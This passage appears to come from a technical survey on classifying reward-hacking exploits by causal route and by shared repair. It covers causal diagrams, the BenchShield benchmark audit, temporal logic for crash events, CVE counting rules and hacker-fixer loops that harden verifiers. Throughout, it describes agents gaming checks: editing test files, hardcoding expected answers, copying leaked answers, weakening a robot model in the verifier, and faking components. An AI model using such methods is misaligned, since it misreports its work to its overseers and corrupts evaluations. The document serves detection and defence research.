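The *mechanism* of an exploit is the ordered list of links from what the agent saw or changed to the score. In C4, the agent edits the test file, the verifier runs the edited tests, and their result becomes the reward. In C1, the agent puts the expected answers in its program, the verifier runs the program on the corresponding inputs, and the reward comes from the outputs matching those answers. Both runs pass the tests, but their mechanisms differ starting at the first link.

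Researchers draw such paths as *causal influence diagrams*. One node stands for the agent's decision, another for the reward, and others for whatever lies between them. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first can directly influence the second. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that, in a diagram with one decision, the agent can have an incentive to control something, such as a test file, exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that thing to the reward. Making the test file read-only removes the arrow from the decision to the file, which breaks the path behind C4.

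An arrow in the diagram shows only that one variable may influence another. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a diagram can therefore rule out a goal of this kind but can't establish that the agent has one. When several paths are open, the diagram also can't show which one a particular run used.

### Testing a link by removing it

The usual way to find out is a counterfactual test: remove the link and check whether the reward survives. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, writes the effect of an event e in a run τ as

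ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ[e → ∅]),

where U is the outcome, and τ[e → ∅] is the run with e deleted or neutralised and everything after it executed again.

We can rescore each recorded boat run, counting only the first hit on each target. Suppose each hit and each crossing of the finish line is worth one point.

| Run | Recorded score | Score if each target pays once | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 60 | 3 | 57 |
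| B2 | 45 | 3 | 42 |
| B3 | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| B4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

B1, B2 and B3 each lose more than 90 percent of their reward, while B4 and B5 lose none. The test therefore groups B3 with B1 and B2, although B3 happens outside the lagoon, and separates B4 from B1, although both boats circle the same water. The change need not be one a designer could make to the game.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used a similar test on written answers. They gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the rule gave the right label to each listed train. Some models listed the label for each train instead of giving a rule that explained them.

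To detect this, they scored each answer twice, once on the original problem and once on a copy in which every train and car had a new name. A genuine rule passes both times, but a list of names fails on the copy. One answer from GPT-5-mini explicitly listed the eastbound trains. One from GPT-5 disguised the list as a rule by naming individual cars that only those trains had. The two answers look different but fail in the same way, so the test groups them together and separates them from genuine rules.

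GPT-5-mini produced 0 such shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral produced none. All of these results come from one kind of logic puzzle, where renaming every object leaves the problem unchanged. Many tasks have no equally clean way to remove a link.

### When the reward survives anyway

Suppose an agent stores the expected answers in its program and also edits the test file so that every test passes without checking anything. If we restore the test file, the stored answers pass the original tests. If we delete the stored answers, the edited tests still pass. Neither change alone affects the reward, so the simple test finds no cause.

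Philosophers call this *preemption*. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) handles such cases by removing the suspected cause while holding some other facts as they actually were. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause.

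In the coding run, no test compared the program's output with an expected answer. If we hold that fixed and undo the edit, the tests no longer pass. The edit was therefore the cause and the stored answers did not contribute, so this run has the mechanism of C4. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) has a related remedy for settings that mix discrete actions with continuous change. It replaces the cause and all the preempted actions with actions that do nothing, then checks whether the effect still occurs.

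Sometimes we have to run the agent again to do the test. For example, to find out whether a program depends on a leaked file, we could hide the file and let the agent continue from that point. The agent might then solve the task honestly and earn the same reward, even though the original reward came through the file. It might also do something different on each run.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) repeats the continuation from a given step many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs. Redrawing an early step also redraws every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome.

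A reward can also depend on two steps together. If the agent had to read a leaked file and copy its contents, removing either step removes the whole reward, so adding the two effects counts the reward twice. Shah divides the credit with *Shapley values*, which average each step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. In a synthetic example, two such steps received values of 0.44 and 0.45. Double counting doesn't matter for identifying the route, since both steps belong to it, but it distorts measurements of how much reward each step accounts for.

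### Why a transcript is not enough

Having a language model read the transcript and name the cause would take less work, but Shah reports that the best such judges identify the responsible step only about 14 percent of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of agent failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label based on a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run.

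Running the counterfactual can be difficult because restoring a saved state may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state several times. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

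The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final grade was the same throughout, so comparing only the rewards would not have revealed the problem. Someone testing a link should first restore the run without any change and confirm that it repeats the original.

### BenchShield's boundaries

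BenchShield, a 2026 system for checking the runs of computer-using agents, uses the idea of a route in real benchmarks. It records events in the evaluation software, so it doesn't depend on the agent's transcript alone. It treats every evaluation as the same six-stage *lifecycle*: set-up, the agent's work, handoff of the result, computation of the outcome, collection of the reward, and release of logs and feedback.

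BenchShield defines seven *integrity dimensions*, which are boundaries that should hold during this lifecycle. The events have fixed types, given in the last column.

| Dimension | What should hold | Event that can reveal a break |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Protected material stays hidden from the agent | *Expose*: the agent gains sight of a hidden file |
| Authority | The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the scoring | *Mutate*: the agent writes to such a file |
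| Handoff | Only declared results enter the scoring | *Handoff* and *Verify*: the scoring runs on an undeclared object |
| Reward provenance | The score comes from trusted scoring output | *Reward*: the software reads the score from a file the agent owns |
| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and malformed results never count as a pass | *Verify*: the scoring fails but the run still passes |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftovers from earlier runs reveal nothing protected | *Release*: protected material reaches the agent |
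| Semantic adequacy | An accepted result means what the benchmark intends | *SemanticWitness*: a reviewer labels the result, with evidence |

Software can check the first six dimensions by recording who read, wrote or submitted what. The seventh requires interpretation, so BenchShield uses language models to assign a label based on the relevant evidence. These labels can flag a run but cannot delete recorded events.

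A *link* is a break in one boundary, and an *episode* is an ordered path that may contain several links. One task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agent submitted a patch that changed the checker's configuration, and the scoring software then rebuilt the project with the patch included. This episode had two links, a break in the authority boundary followed by a break in the handoff boundary.

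In the other task, the agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. The correct groupings were available online, and the exploit was to copy them into the answer file. This route crossed the observation boundary, and the resulting file passed every structural check. Both exploits can earn a pass from scoring software that nobody has tampered with, so neither the score nor the software that produced it distinguishes them.

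### When BenchShield counts two exploits as the same

BenchShield uses one rule to decide whether two links are the same and another to decide whether two episodes are. Two failures share a dimension only if they break the same boundary and require the same evidence and repair. For example, an agent may be able to write to the verifier even when a benchmark's tests are secret, so secrecy and write access belong to different dimensions.

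Within a run, repeated attempts count as one episode if they use the same channel and as separate episodes if they use independent causal routes. An agent that tries five times to overwrite the same results file has one episode, or two if it also copies a leaked answer. For the boats, this rule would count a hundred circuits of the lagoon as one exploit.

The researchers used these definitions to label 456 trajectories from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Three annotators reviewed each trajectory independently, and the researchers then settled the disagreements. They found 419 exploit episodes in 314 trajectories. Eighty of those trajectories contained more than one episode, with 185 episodes among them, or about 2.3 each, so a detector that gave each run a single label would miss many routes. Exploits appeared in 69 percent of this selected collection, which is not an estimate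 of the rate across all the runs.

BenchShield also searches for possible routes before any agent runs, by tracing how an agent's influence could spread through the task's files and software. The researchers compared it with BenchJack, a scanner that checks for a fixed list of weaknesses. The table gives the share of labelled routes that each tool found in at least one of five attempts. "Same channel" means the tool also named the channel the exploit used.

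| Benchmark | Tool | Right dimension | Same channel | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | BenchJack | 60% | 27% | 25% |
| SkillsBench | BenchShield | 93% | 67% | 88% |
| ClawsBench | BenchJack | 94% | 56% | 94% |
| ClawsBench | BenchShield | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | BenchJack | 48% | 16% | 23% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | BenchShield | 80% | 43% | 77% |

The dimensions are much easier to recover than the channels. On Terminal-Bench 3, BenchShield named the right channel in a single attempt only 29 percent of the time on average. The channel matters because two exploits can cross the same boundaries through unrelated files. The comparison with BenchJack may favour BenchShield, since the researchers had to translate BenchJack's findings into BenchShield's dimensions. These figures all measure recall, so a tool could raise them by reporting many routes that no agent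 ever uses.

Records from the run itself are better evidence of which route an agent took. In a separate test, BenchShield had to distinguish safe runs, honest runs on vulnerable tasks, and runs that used an exploit. It classified 126 of 144 runs and was right on 96 percent of those. A language model given only the task, the transcript and the outcome was right on 36 percent of a sample of runs with and without exploits.

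The rule is harder to apply to failed attempts, because no path reaches the reward. In one run, the agent could not write to the folder that held the graded answers, so it used an unprotected service of the sandbox to put a file there. The verifier rejected the file and the agent scored zero, but BenchShield still records a violation. A comparison between this run and a successful one has to be based on the links the agent completed or the route it was attempting.

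### Turning movement into events

Routes through files and tests come in discrete steps, while a boat's position changes continuously. A *labelling function* can turn those continuous positions into discrete labels. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines it as a map from each transition (a state, an action and the next state) to the set of statements that are true of that transition, for example "target 2 gives a reward". Every position from which the boat hits target 2 gets the same label, so small differences caused by waves or rounding don't change it.

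Suppose targets 1 to 3 are in the lagoon and targets 4 and 5 are elsewhere. The boats' payments then form these sequences:

- B1: 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, …
- B2: 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, …
- B3: 4, 5, 4, 5, …
- B4: 1, 2, 3, finish
- B5: finish, finish, finish, …

*Temporal logic* can describe patterns in such sequences. Let pᵢ mean "target i pays", let ◇ mean "now or at some later step", and let ○ mean "at the next step". The formula

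◇(pᵢ ∧ ○◇pᵢ)

is true if target i pays at some point and pays again later. B1, B2 and B3 satisfy it for at least one target, and B4 and B5 do not. The event has to be the payment rather than the contact, because a boat that touched a target for three steps in a row would otherwise satisfy the formula after a single hit.

This description also gives a definite boundary in the chain of runs from B4 to B1. A run is in the class if the boat makes at least two loops of the lagoon. But the class would also include a run in which a boat racing as intended hit one target twice by accident. Requiring ten repeats would exclude that run, though someone would have to choose the number ten.

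### Events in simulated crashes

Researchers who test driving software already use this kind of description. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to drive one car on a simulated highway and rewarded it for collisions with the car under test, to find faults in that car's controller. But the agent could also earn reward by driving so badly that the tested car had no chance to react, which they describe as reward hacking.

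They wrote three temporal-logic rules to recognise such crashes. The rules detect when the agent's car cuts in too close, brakes when it is already too close in front, or accelerates into the other car from behind. The first rule, for example, is true if at some moment before the crash the agent's car cuts in and the gap is below a calculated safe distance. Each rule covers crashes at many speeds and positions, so the three could serve as exploit classes, but they were used in the study only to identify invalid crashes.

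Humeniuk and colleagues then grouped the valid crashes. They encoded each one as a sequence with one number per time step, using 6 for a cut-in, 7 for braking in the same lane, 999 for the collision and 0 for nothing notable. They measured the distance between two sequences as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Clustering reduced about 200 crashes for each controller to about 12 patterns. They explain that comparing raw positions and speeds can put two cut-ins in different groups even if they differ only slightly in sideways position.

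However, their sequences still contain the timing. In their example 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999, a car cuts in, brakes and is hit. Starting the same events three steps later gives a sequence at distance 3 from the original, while removing the cut-in gives one at distance only 1. If zeros are removed and repeated events merged, the original and the delayed crash both become 6, 7, 999, and the crash without a cut-in is still one step away. But timing can be part of the cause, since a car that brakes immediately after cutting in leaves less time to react.

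Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, applied temporal logic to a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They used data from 10,000 simulated encounters, including 863 near collisions, with 77 measurements per second. Their program built a decision tree whose branches are logical formulas, chosen to separate near collisions from other encounters. One tree sorted the near collisions into six categories. In one category, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction, so following the instruction brought the aircraft closer together.

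The tree selects formulas that predict near collisions, so although this reads like a causal explanation, the formula may only describe something that accompanies the cause. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) comes closer to a causal test because it checks whether a formula can produce new failures, which is harder than classifying old ones. It searched for a formula describing disturbances that make a simulated vehicle fail, and found about ten times as many failures as a standard sampling method.

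Event descriptions also depend on detecting the events correctly. Parac and Nodari (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, point out that real-world labelling functions are noisy. Suppose a camera wrongly reports a repeated hit in 1 percent of time steps, with independent errors. Over a 200-step run without the exploit, the probability of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. In a simulator, the designer can avoid this by reading the rewards directly from the software that issues them.

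### Who chooses the events

B1, B2 and B3 share a route if the relevant event is "a target gives reward again". If the event is "a lagoon target gives reward again", only B1 and B2 share a route. If it is "anything gives reward again", B1, B2, B3 and B5 all share one. All three descriptions are true, and each gives a route that passes the counterfactual test.

Theories of causation do not remove this choice. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) defines causes relative to a model, so one event can cause another in one model but not in a different one. *Mechanisms and natural kinds* argues that convention is unavoidable in deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins.

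BenchShield limits the choice by fixing its boundaries before considering any particular task. It can still be hard to decide where a route begins. In one task, the agent had to write a program to generate movements for a two-legged robot. The program it submitted also changed the verifier's model of the robot, making the robot's parts almost weightless so that nearly any movement would pass.

The agent had written only to permitted files. The verifier made the forbidden change when it ran the program, so the verifier would be listed as the source in a record of changes. BenchShield attributed the change to the agent only because a reviewing model read the program.

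*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids the problem by planting the exploits. Each exploit has a test that checks the agent's observation and action at a single step, so the designers know in advance which event to look for. The main measure records only whether any test was triggered, but recording each test separately would also tell the exploits apart.

### Chains that overlap

Two routes can share one link and differ in another. Among the episodes labelled in BenchShield, 24 went from a break in authority to an untrusted source of reward, 21 went from a break in authority to a failure that counted as a pass, and 13 went from a break in handoff to the same kind of failure. The 21 belong with the 24 if episodes are grouped by their first link, and with the 13 if they are grouped by their last.

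Treating two episodes as the same exploit because they share any link fails for the same reason as treating them as the same because they share a category label. The 21 episodes share a link with each of the other groups, but the 24 and the 13 have none in common. Matching whole chains avoids this problem, but it creates a new class whenever an agent adds one link to a chain.

### Rewards from a learned model

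The rule is hardest to apply when the verifier is a reward model. A reward model computes a single score from the whole answer, and tone, length and content can all affect that score at once. Flattery also involves no separate step, such as editing a file or crossing a boundary, that would identify its route to reward.

Researchers can still look for partial routes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers, proposes mechanisms that might explain the difference, and tests them with counterfactuals. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) looks for neurons in the reward model whose activity follows a surface feature. It then holds their activity constant and measures how much the rest of the answer affects the score.

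These tests are less exact than restoring a test file. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) explains that an ideal counterfactual text would change one attribute and keep everything else that produced the answer constant. Producing such a text is intractable, so the paper uses a language model to write approximations. A rewrite that removes flattery may also shorten the answer, so either could have changed the score.

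Even if measured exactly, the links from action to reward would vary in strength rather than being simply present or absent. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses *path-specific effects*, which measure how much of an action's effect on the outcome passes through a chosen path. Suppose one answer gains 2 points through its flattering tone and 1 through its length, while another gains 1 through tone and 2 through length. Both gain points through the same two paths, but in different proportions. Deciding whether they are the same exploit requires a threshold, which brings back the problem that closeness is not transitive.

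### Results on the test cases

The table classifies the boats and the programs under several descriptions of the route. C5 is outside the first coding class because its own table still gives correct answers when the verifier uses new inputs that the task allows, whereas C1, C2 and C3 fail on them.

| Route | Groups | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target pays again | {B1, B2, B3}, {B4}, {B5} | 1 | 1 |
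| A lagoon target pays again | {B1, B2}, {B3}, {B4}, {B5} | 1 | 1/3 |
| Anything pays again | {B1, B2, B3, B5}, {B4} | 1/2 | 1 |
| Stored answers match fixed test inputs | {C1, C2, C3}, {C4}, {C5} | 1 | 1 |
| The same, including where the answers came from | {C1, C2}, {C3}, {C4}, {C5} | 1 | 1/3 |
| Last link only: passing the tests gives reward | {C1, C2, C3, C4, C5} | 3/10 | 1 |

The fifth row assumes that the agent in C3 found the data file instead of writing it.

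As with successor features, the two perfect scores are partly circular, because the descriptions name the flaws. BenchShield's results are a better guide to cases where the routes are not known in advance. In those results, finding the right boundary was fairly reliable, but finding the exact channel was not.

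## Same repair: exploits that one fix stops

BenchShield uses repair as one of its tests for whether two failures cross the same boundary, but repair can also define sameness on its own. Two exploits then count as the same if one fix stops both, whatever the agent did to earn the reward. This suits engineers, who often want to know how many fixes they need to make.

The rule depends on which fixes count. An *admissible repair* is a permitted change to the reward, verifier or environment that blocks an exploit and still lets honest solutions pass. Without the condition about honest solutions, a verifier that rejected everything would count as an admissible repair for every exploit.

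### Two versions of the rule

Suppose engineers write a list of admissible repairs. The *shared-fix rule* counts two exploits as the same if some repair on the list blocks both. The *no-separate-fix rule* counts them as the same if no repair on the list blocks one without the other.

The shared-fix rule is not transitive. Suppose the agent in C3 found its data file in the environment, so that either fresh test inputs or hiding the file would block the exploit. Suppose also that the file contains a password, which another run, P, uses to change its score. Fresh inputs block C1 and C3, and hiding the file blocks C3 and P. So C1 matches C3 and C3 matches P, but no repair on the list blocks both C1 and P.

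The rule becomes useless if engineers may combine repairs. A single update could introduce fresh inputs and hide the file, which would block all three exploits. More generally, if every exploit in a collection has a repair, one update containing all the repairs blocks them all, so they fall into one class. Requiring each repair to be a single change doesn't help much, because someone has to decide what counts as a single change.

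If the team only requires that a repair let some honest solution pass, combining admissible repairs may produce an inadmissible one. For example, one filter might reject every program that contains a loop, and another every program that doesn't. Each lets some honest programs through, but together they reject everything. Rejecting such combinations as inadmissible would prevent some false merges, but only by accident.

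The no-separate-fix rule is an equivalence relation. Let S(x) be the set of listed repairs that block exploit x. No repair blocks x without y, or y without x, exactly when

S(x) = S(y).

Equality is transitive, so the rule always gives a partition. A list of n repairs allows at most 2ⁿ classes.

Combining repairs usually doesn't change these classes. If a combined repair blocks x but not y, at least one of its parts normally blocks x and none of them blocks y, so the part that blocks x already separates the two exploits. The exception is a run with a backup route, such as the earlier example that both stored the answers and edited the tests. Removing that run's reward requires both fresh inputs and a read-only test file.

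This version has a weakness, because adding a repair to the list can split classes but never merge them. A repair could ban a single run, for example by rejecting one exact transcript. Such a ban harms no honest solution, so it is an admissible repair. But if the list includes one for every exploit, each exploit has its own class, and the rule becomes exact matching again.

### The test cases under different lists of repairs

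The table shows what three possible repairs do to the coding cases. Fresh inputs do not block C4, because its edited tests accept any output.

| Repair | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 (honest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the program on fresh inputs | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| Make the test file read-only | Passes | Passes | Passes | Blocked | Passes |
| Reject long chains of if-statements | Blocked | Blocked | Passes | Passes | Passes |

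If the only fixes on the list are fresh inputs and a read-only test file, the no-separate-fix rule gives two classes of exploit, {C1, C2, C3} and {C4}. Adding the filter for if-statements puts C3 in its own class, because the filter blocks C1 and C2 but not C3.

Excluding repairs that block honest solutions is not enough to keep C1 and C3 together. An engineer could exclude the filter on those grounds, because it would reject an honest program that used a long chain of if-statements to assign incomes to tax bands. But hiding the data file also separates C3 from C1, and no honest solution needs that file.

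For the boats, rewarding each target only once blocks B1, B2 and B3, and rewarding only the first crossing of the finish line blocks B5. These two repairs give the classes {B1, B2, B3} and {B5}. If we also consider removing the lagoon targets as a possible repair, B3 separates from B1 and B2.

| Rule and list of repairs | Groups | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fix: fresh inputs, read-only tests, and both together | {C1, C2, C3, C4}, {C5} | 1/2 | 1 |
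| No separate fix: fresh inputs, read-only tests | {C1, C2, C3}, {C4}, {C5} | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus the filter for if-statements | {C1, C2}, {C3}, {C4}, {C5} | 1 | 1/3 |
| No separate fix: a ban on each exact run | None | Undefined | 0 |
| No separate fix: each target pays once, the finish line pays once | {B1, B2, B3}, {B4}, {B5} | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus removing the lagoon targets | {B1, B2}, {B3}, {B4}, {B5} | 1 | 1/3 |
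| No separate fix: only one repair, under which nothing pays twice | {B1, B2, B3, B5}, {B4} | 1/2 | 1 |

One way to choose the list is to keep the fewest repairs that together block every known exploit. For C1 to C4, fresh inputs and a read-only test file are enough, and no other pair of the repairs mentioned so far blocks all four, so an engineer might not bother to hide the data file. However, a larger collection of exploits can have several equally short lists that give different classes. Finding a shortest list is also a set cover problem, and no known algorithm solves every large case of that problem efficiently.

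### How a vulnerability registry counts

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) registry, which assigns ID numbers to publicly known security vulnerabilities, has also had to decide when to count several vulnerabilities as one. In early 2016, its analysts gave separate IDs to vulnerabilities of different types, and one ID to those of the same type in the same product version.

*Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), written by HSSEDI for the US Department of Homeland Security, advised the registry to stop using vulnerability types to count entries. Security experts disagreed on whether to define a type by cause, impact or method of attack, and identifying the type took a lot of research. Taxonomies of reward hacking have the same problems. HSSEDI proposed asking instead whether each vulnerability was "independently fixable",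 and expected this to cut processing time by about 10 percent.

This test closely resembles the no-separate-fix rule. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, an older version of the registry's instructions, the count depends on whether someone could write a fix for one bug alone. Combining several fixes in one update does not change the count.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect in August, keep the test. They also count interdependent conditions as one vulnerability. For example, if a program writes past the end of its reserved memory only after a number has grown too large for its storage, the two programming errors get one ID.

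Under the rules, an analyst who cannot tell whether two issues are independently fixable should assign one ID, which risks a false merge. But if it is unclear whether two products share the vulnerable code, the analyst should assign separate IDs, which risks a false split. The rules also let analysts merge or split IDs later, and explicitly leave the meaning of "independently fixable" to their judgment. The registry therefore has no fixed list of admissible repairs either.

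### Sorting crashes by the patch that stops them

Researchers can test a repair for a program crash directly by running the same input on the repaired program. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, did this with 57,142 inputs that crashed the programming tool cxxfilt. They built 812 later versions, one for each relevant change to the source code, ran every input on every version, and grouped the inputs by the change that stopped the crash.

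A change can stop a crash by accident, because some memory errors crash a program only under certain conditions. Klees and colleagues therefore used tools that report memory errors even when the program keeps running. They also read each change that stopped a crash to check that it fixed only one bug. In one case, developers had imported a batch of fixes together, and the researchers split it by hand into five parts.

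Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs. The table compares this with two common shortcuts for counting bugs.

| What the method compares | Groups for the nine bugs |
|---|---|
| The fix that stops the crash | 9 |
| The last three functions in the stack trace | 595 |
| Which branches of the program ran | 57,044 |

The branch-based method counts a crash as new if it runs a branch that no earlier crash ran, or skips one that every earlier crash ran. It therefore counts one bug more than once whenever the program can reach it by different paths. Comparing stack traces did much better, but it still split single bugs and merged different ones. The crashes from one bug had 362 different traces, and about 16 percent of traces occurred with more than one bug. Another bug caused only two crashes, both with traces that also occurred with other bugs, so keeping one crash per trace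 could have discarded the only evidence of that bug.

The choice of rule also affected a comparison between two fuzzing programs. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than its predecessor AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in the number of bugs was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

This experiment covers only one program, and the grouping depends on the order of the developers' fixes. Suppose the developers first hide C3's data file, then introduce fresh test inputs a month later. C3 stops working after the first fix and C1 after the second. If they introduce fresh inputs first, both exploits stop at once and appear to be the same.

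### Patches that cover too much

Grouping by patch also assumes that each patch fixes only one bug. *FuzzerAid* (2022) states this assumption when it says that two crashes stopped by the same patch have the same cause only if the patch is minimal. But checking whether a patch is minimal requires deciding what counts as one bug, which is what grouping by patch was supposed to determine.

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019) describes a programming contest in which people made this decision by hand. Teams wrote programs, and other teams reported bugs in them. A team could show that several reports about its program concerned the same defect by submitting one fix for all of them. The organisers then checked that the fix addressed only one defect, which was their most time-consuming task. Because the organisers might reject a general fix as covering too much, teams also had a reason to write several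 narrow fixes where one general fix would have been acceptable.

*PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) automated the sorting. Its language-model agents write patches for crashes that fuzzers find. When a new crash arrives, the system reruns it on programs with the earlier patches and discards it as a duplicate if one of those patches stops it. After writing a new patch, the system checks the crashes still in the queue in the same way.

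PatchIsland competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. It wrote 42 patches and removed 65 of 122 crash reports as duplicates. Another 17 reports came from two vulnerabilities that it failed to patch, so it could not group them. Grouping by repair would fail in the same way for a reward exploit with no known repair.

The system also merges two patches if the newer one stops every crash that the older one stopped. Kim and colleagues warn that this can create a "superman patch", which fixes several issues at once. A detector that used such a patch to define a class would group separate flaws together, as the shared-fix rule does when engineers combine repairs.

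One patch from the contest shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a single flaw. A parser's checks for the words "true", "false" and "null" all had the same mistake, which let them read past the end of the input. The organisers had planted the three errors as separate vulnerabilities, but PatchIsland treated them as one issue and corrected them in a single patch, although its crash report concerned only "true". The no-separate-fix rule counts three flaws, because a programmer could correct each check separately, but it would be just as natural to say that the parser's author made one mistake three times. Kim and colleagues call the equivalence of vulnerabilities extremely subjective.

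Some patches only hid the symptom. One caught an error at the top level and returned nothing, leaving the faulty code in place. A patch like this could catch the same kind of error from unrelated bugs, so grouping bugs by the patch that stops them would merge those bugs. Kim and colleagues found that 10 of the 14 patches for unplanted vulnerabilities were incorrect in this sense, compared with one of 28 for planted vulnerabilities. They attribute the difference to tests of the program's normal functions, which existed only for the planted ones. For reward exploits, honest solutions have to serve as those tests.

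### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, applied repeated repair to reward exploits. Their method uses three language-model agents:

1. A *hacker* has up to three attempts to earn full reward without solving the task.
2. If it succeeds, a *fixer* studies the exploit and changes the verifier to block it.
3. A *solver* attempts the task honestly with the new verifier. If it fails, the system discards the change and tells the fixer what went wrong.

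The loop then repeats with the repaired verifier. It stops when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds of attack and repair. The solver checks that each repair is admissible.

A single repair may not stop every exploit of a task. In one task, an agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Three independent exploits passed the checks without a working display: fake packages, a fake process, and a fake version of the program that reports the resolutions. Checking that this program is genuine blocks only the third exploit. The no-separate-fix rule therefore separates that exploit from the other two, while a broad category such as "faked component" would group all three.

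By contrast, exploits of otherwise unrelated tasks can belong to the same class if the tasks share a verifier. KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast programs for graphics processors, uses the same evaluation code for all 100 tasks in the experiment. An exploit that interferes with the timing can work on every task, and one repair can block it everywhere. Zhong and colleagues therefore gave the fixers a shared pool of repairs. The final verifier for one task contained contributions from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

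To test the repaired verifiers, the researchers gave a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, descriptions of exploits that others had published. On KernelBench, 133 attacks based on 15 strategies succeeded 62 percent of the time before the repairs and never afterwards. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which are much more varied, the success rate fell only from 50 to 39 percent. Attacks on those tasks made without descriptions of known exploits succeeded 39 percent of the time before the repairs and 17 percent afterwards.

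The final KernelBench verifier had six layers of defence, including protected timing and unpredictable random numbers. Testing each layer alone against each of the 15 strategies would give the sets S(x) required by the no-separate-fix rule. Success rates for the whole verifier don't show which layer stopped which strategy, so they cannot provide these sets.

A broader repair can change how many flaws there appear to be. In the follow-up *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) moved each verifier to an isolated environment before starting the loop, and copied over only the files the agent was supposed to produce. They gave Claude Opus 5 eight published strategies that all interfere with software the verifier relies on. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, isolation alone cut the model's success rate from 95 to 18 percent. Under the shared-fix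 rule, most of these strategies could count as one exploit. If engineers had protected each piece of software separately, the no-separate-fix rule would have divided the strategies into several exploits.

### Which honest solutions have to pass

These experiments also show how hard it is to check that a repair is admissible. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a stored reference solution, which took less compute to run. The reference did not use a standard method for loading custom code, so nothing stopped the fixers from blocking that method.

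After five rounds, the published attacks succeeded only 5 percent of the time, but the verifier also rejected every honest program that Gemini wrote. When the researchers relaxed the overly strict checks, the verifier accepted 98 percent of the honest programs, but attacks succeeded 41 percent of the time, so much of the apparent protection had come from rejecting everything. After eight rounds and the same relaxation, the verifier accepted 98 percent of honest programs and blocked every attack.

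On Terminal Bench, with a language model as the solver, the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76 to 65 percent. One repair checked a program's intermediate calculations against a reference. It stopped agents from faking success but also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different mathematical objective. The solver needs only one honest solution to pass, so its success doesn't guarantee that a repair accepts the others.

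Zeng and colleagues used stricter checks, in which a reviewing model examines each change, a collection of known honest solutions must still pass, and a new solver must succeed without help. Claude Opus 5 solved Terminal Bench tasks honestly in 91 percent of attempts with these checks, compared with 71 percent without them. However, the checks slightly weakened protection against attackers that could read the verifier, which succeeded 63 percent of the time instead of 58 percent.

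Even with a large collection of honest solutions, a repair can appear admissible until someone solves the task in a new way. In one task, all 11 stored solutions passed after a repair, but a new solver's program needed a file that the repair no longer copied to the verifier. The fixer then added the file. Removing such a repair from the list of admissible repairs could merge two classes of exploits that it had separated.

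Some exploits have no admissible repair within the verifier. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Secure and ordinary deletion leave the same observable result inside the test environment, so any change to the verifier that blocks the shortcut also blocks the honest solution. If the list of repairs contains only changes to the verifier, S(x) is empty for both solutions, and the no-separate-fix rule puts the exploit in the same class as honest work, though redesigning the environment could separate them.

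### Re-scoring stored runs

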